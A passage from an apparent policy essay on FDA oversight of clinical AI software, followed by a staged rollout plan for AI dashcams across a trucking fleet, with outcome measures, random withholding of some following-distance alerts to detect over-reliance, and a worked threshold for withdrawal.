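Both sides sometimes overstate the change. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. Dropping the required list seems reasonable. The greater weakness is that FDA asks for usability testing only "in some cases", so a tool can go unregulated without anyone measuring how often clinicians follow its wrong advice.

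The FDA may yet ask more of tools still regulated as devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and invited comments on testing them before and after sale (FDA, 2026). Healthcare providers are lobbying the agency to make developers responsible for these devices' safety, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Developers are well placed to test the software, but they don't control how many patients a clinic gives each doctor.

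### A plan for one fleet

Suppose a haulier with 600 trucks at 12 depots wants to introduce AI cameras. It could put the depots into three groups at random and start coaching in one group at a time.

| Months | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Record only | Record only | Record only |
| 4–6 | Coaching | Record only | Record only |
| 7–9 | Coaching | Coaching | Record only |
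| 10–11 | Coaching | Coaching | Coaching |
| 12 | Alerts and scores off | Coaching | Coaching |

During the first three months, the cameras record but give no alerts or scores. The recordings provide a baseline and let the fleet find false alarms before drivers hear them. Coaching whole depots avoids the problem of a manager raising everyone's quota at once. The fleet should keep the detection software and thresholds unchanged throughout, or rerun old video through each new version.

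Crashes alone can't decide the matter. At one crash a year for every five trucks, each group of 200 would have about ten in three months, and a 20% fall would mean two fewer. The fleet should count crashes but rely mainly on measures that the coach doesn't score:

- Phone use and long looks away in randomly chosen video
- Trips in bad weather and hours driven at night
- Time between a fatigue alarm and the next stop
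- Deliveries and working hours per shift

With 2,000 random clips from each group, the fleet would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a rise in phone use from 5% to 7%. The chance is lower if clips from the same driver or depot tend to be alike.

The fleet can't plant real hazards on the road, so the camera could withhold one in ten following-distance alerts at random and record how soon the driver drops back. If drivers used to correct 60% of short gaps unprompted and now correct only 40%, they have begun to wait for the alert. The fleet should tell drivers that some alerts will be missing. Knowing this may also make them more careful, since people in the early simulator experiment watched more closely when the computer's reliability varied. The fleet should never withhold collision or drowsiness alerts, or tamper with a warning that the law requires.

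In month 12, group A works without alerts or scores while the cameras keep recording. If its drivers do worse than at baseline, allowing for changes in the other groups, the fleet should schedule regular periods without alerts.

The fleet should set its threshold for withdrawal before anyone sees the results. Suppose it expects coaching to cut crash risk by 6%, that 20% of driving hours are at night, and that an hour at night is twice as dangerous as one by day. The average risk per hour is then 1.2 times the daytime risk. If the share of night driving rises to x, the average becomes 1 + x times the daytime risk, and the whole benefit disappears when

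0.94 × (1 + x) = 1.2.

This gives x = 0.28. The fleet could investigate at 24%, when about half the benefit has gone, and stop at 28%. It should subtract any rise at depots still waiting for coaching, because that rise might be seasonal.

The fleet should decide what to withdraw based on the cause. If dispatchers have scheduled more night work because the trucks have fatigue alarms, the fleet should restore the old schedule and keep the alarms. If drivers are following more closely because they expect an alert, it should first explain the camera's limits and withhold more alerts, then switch the feature off if neither works within three months.
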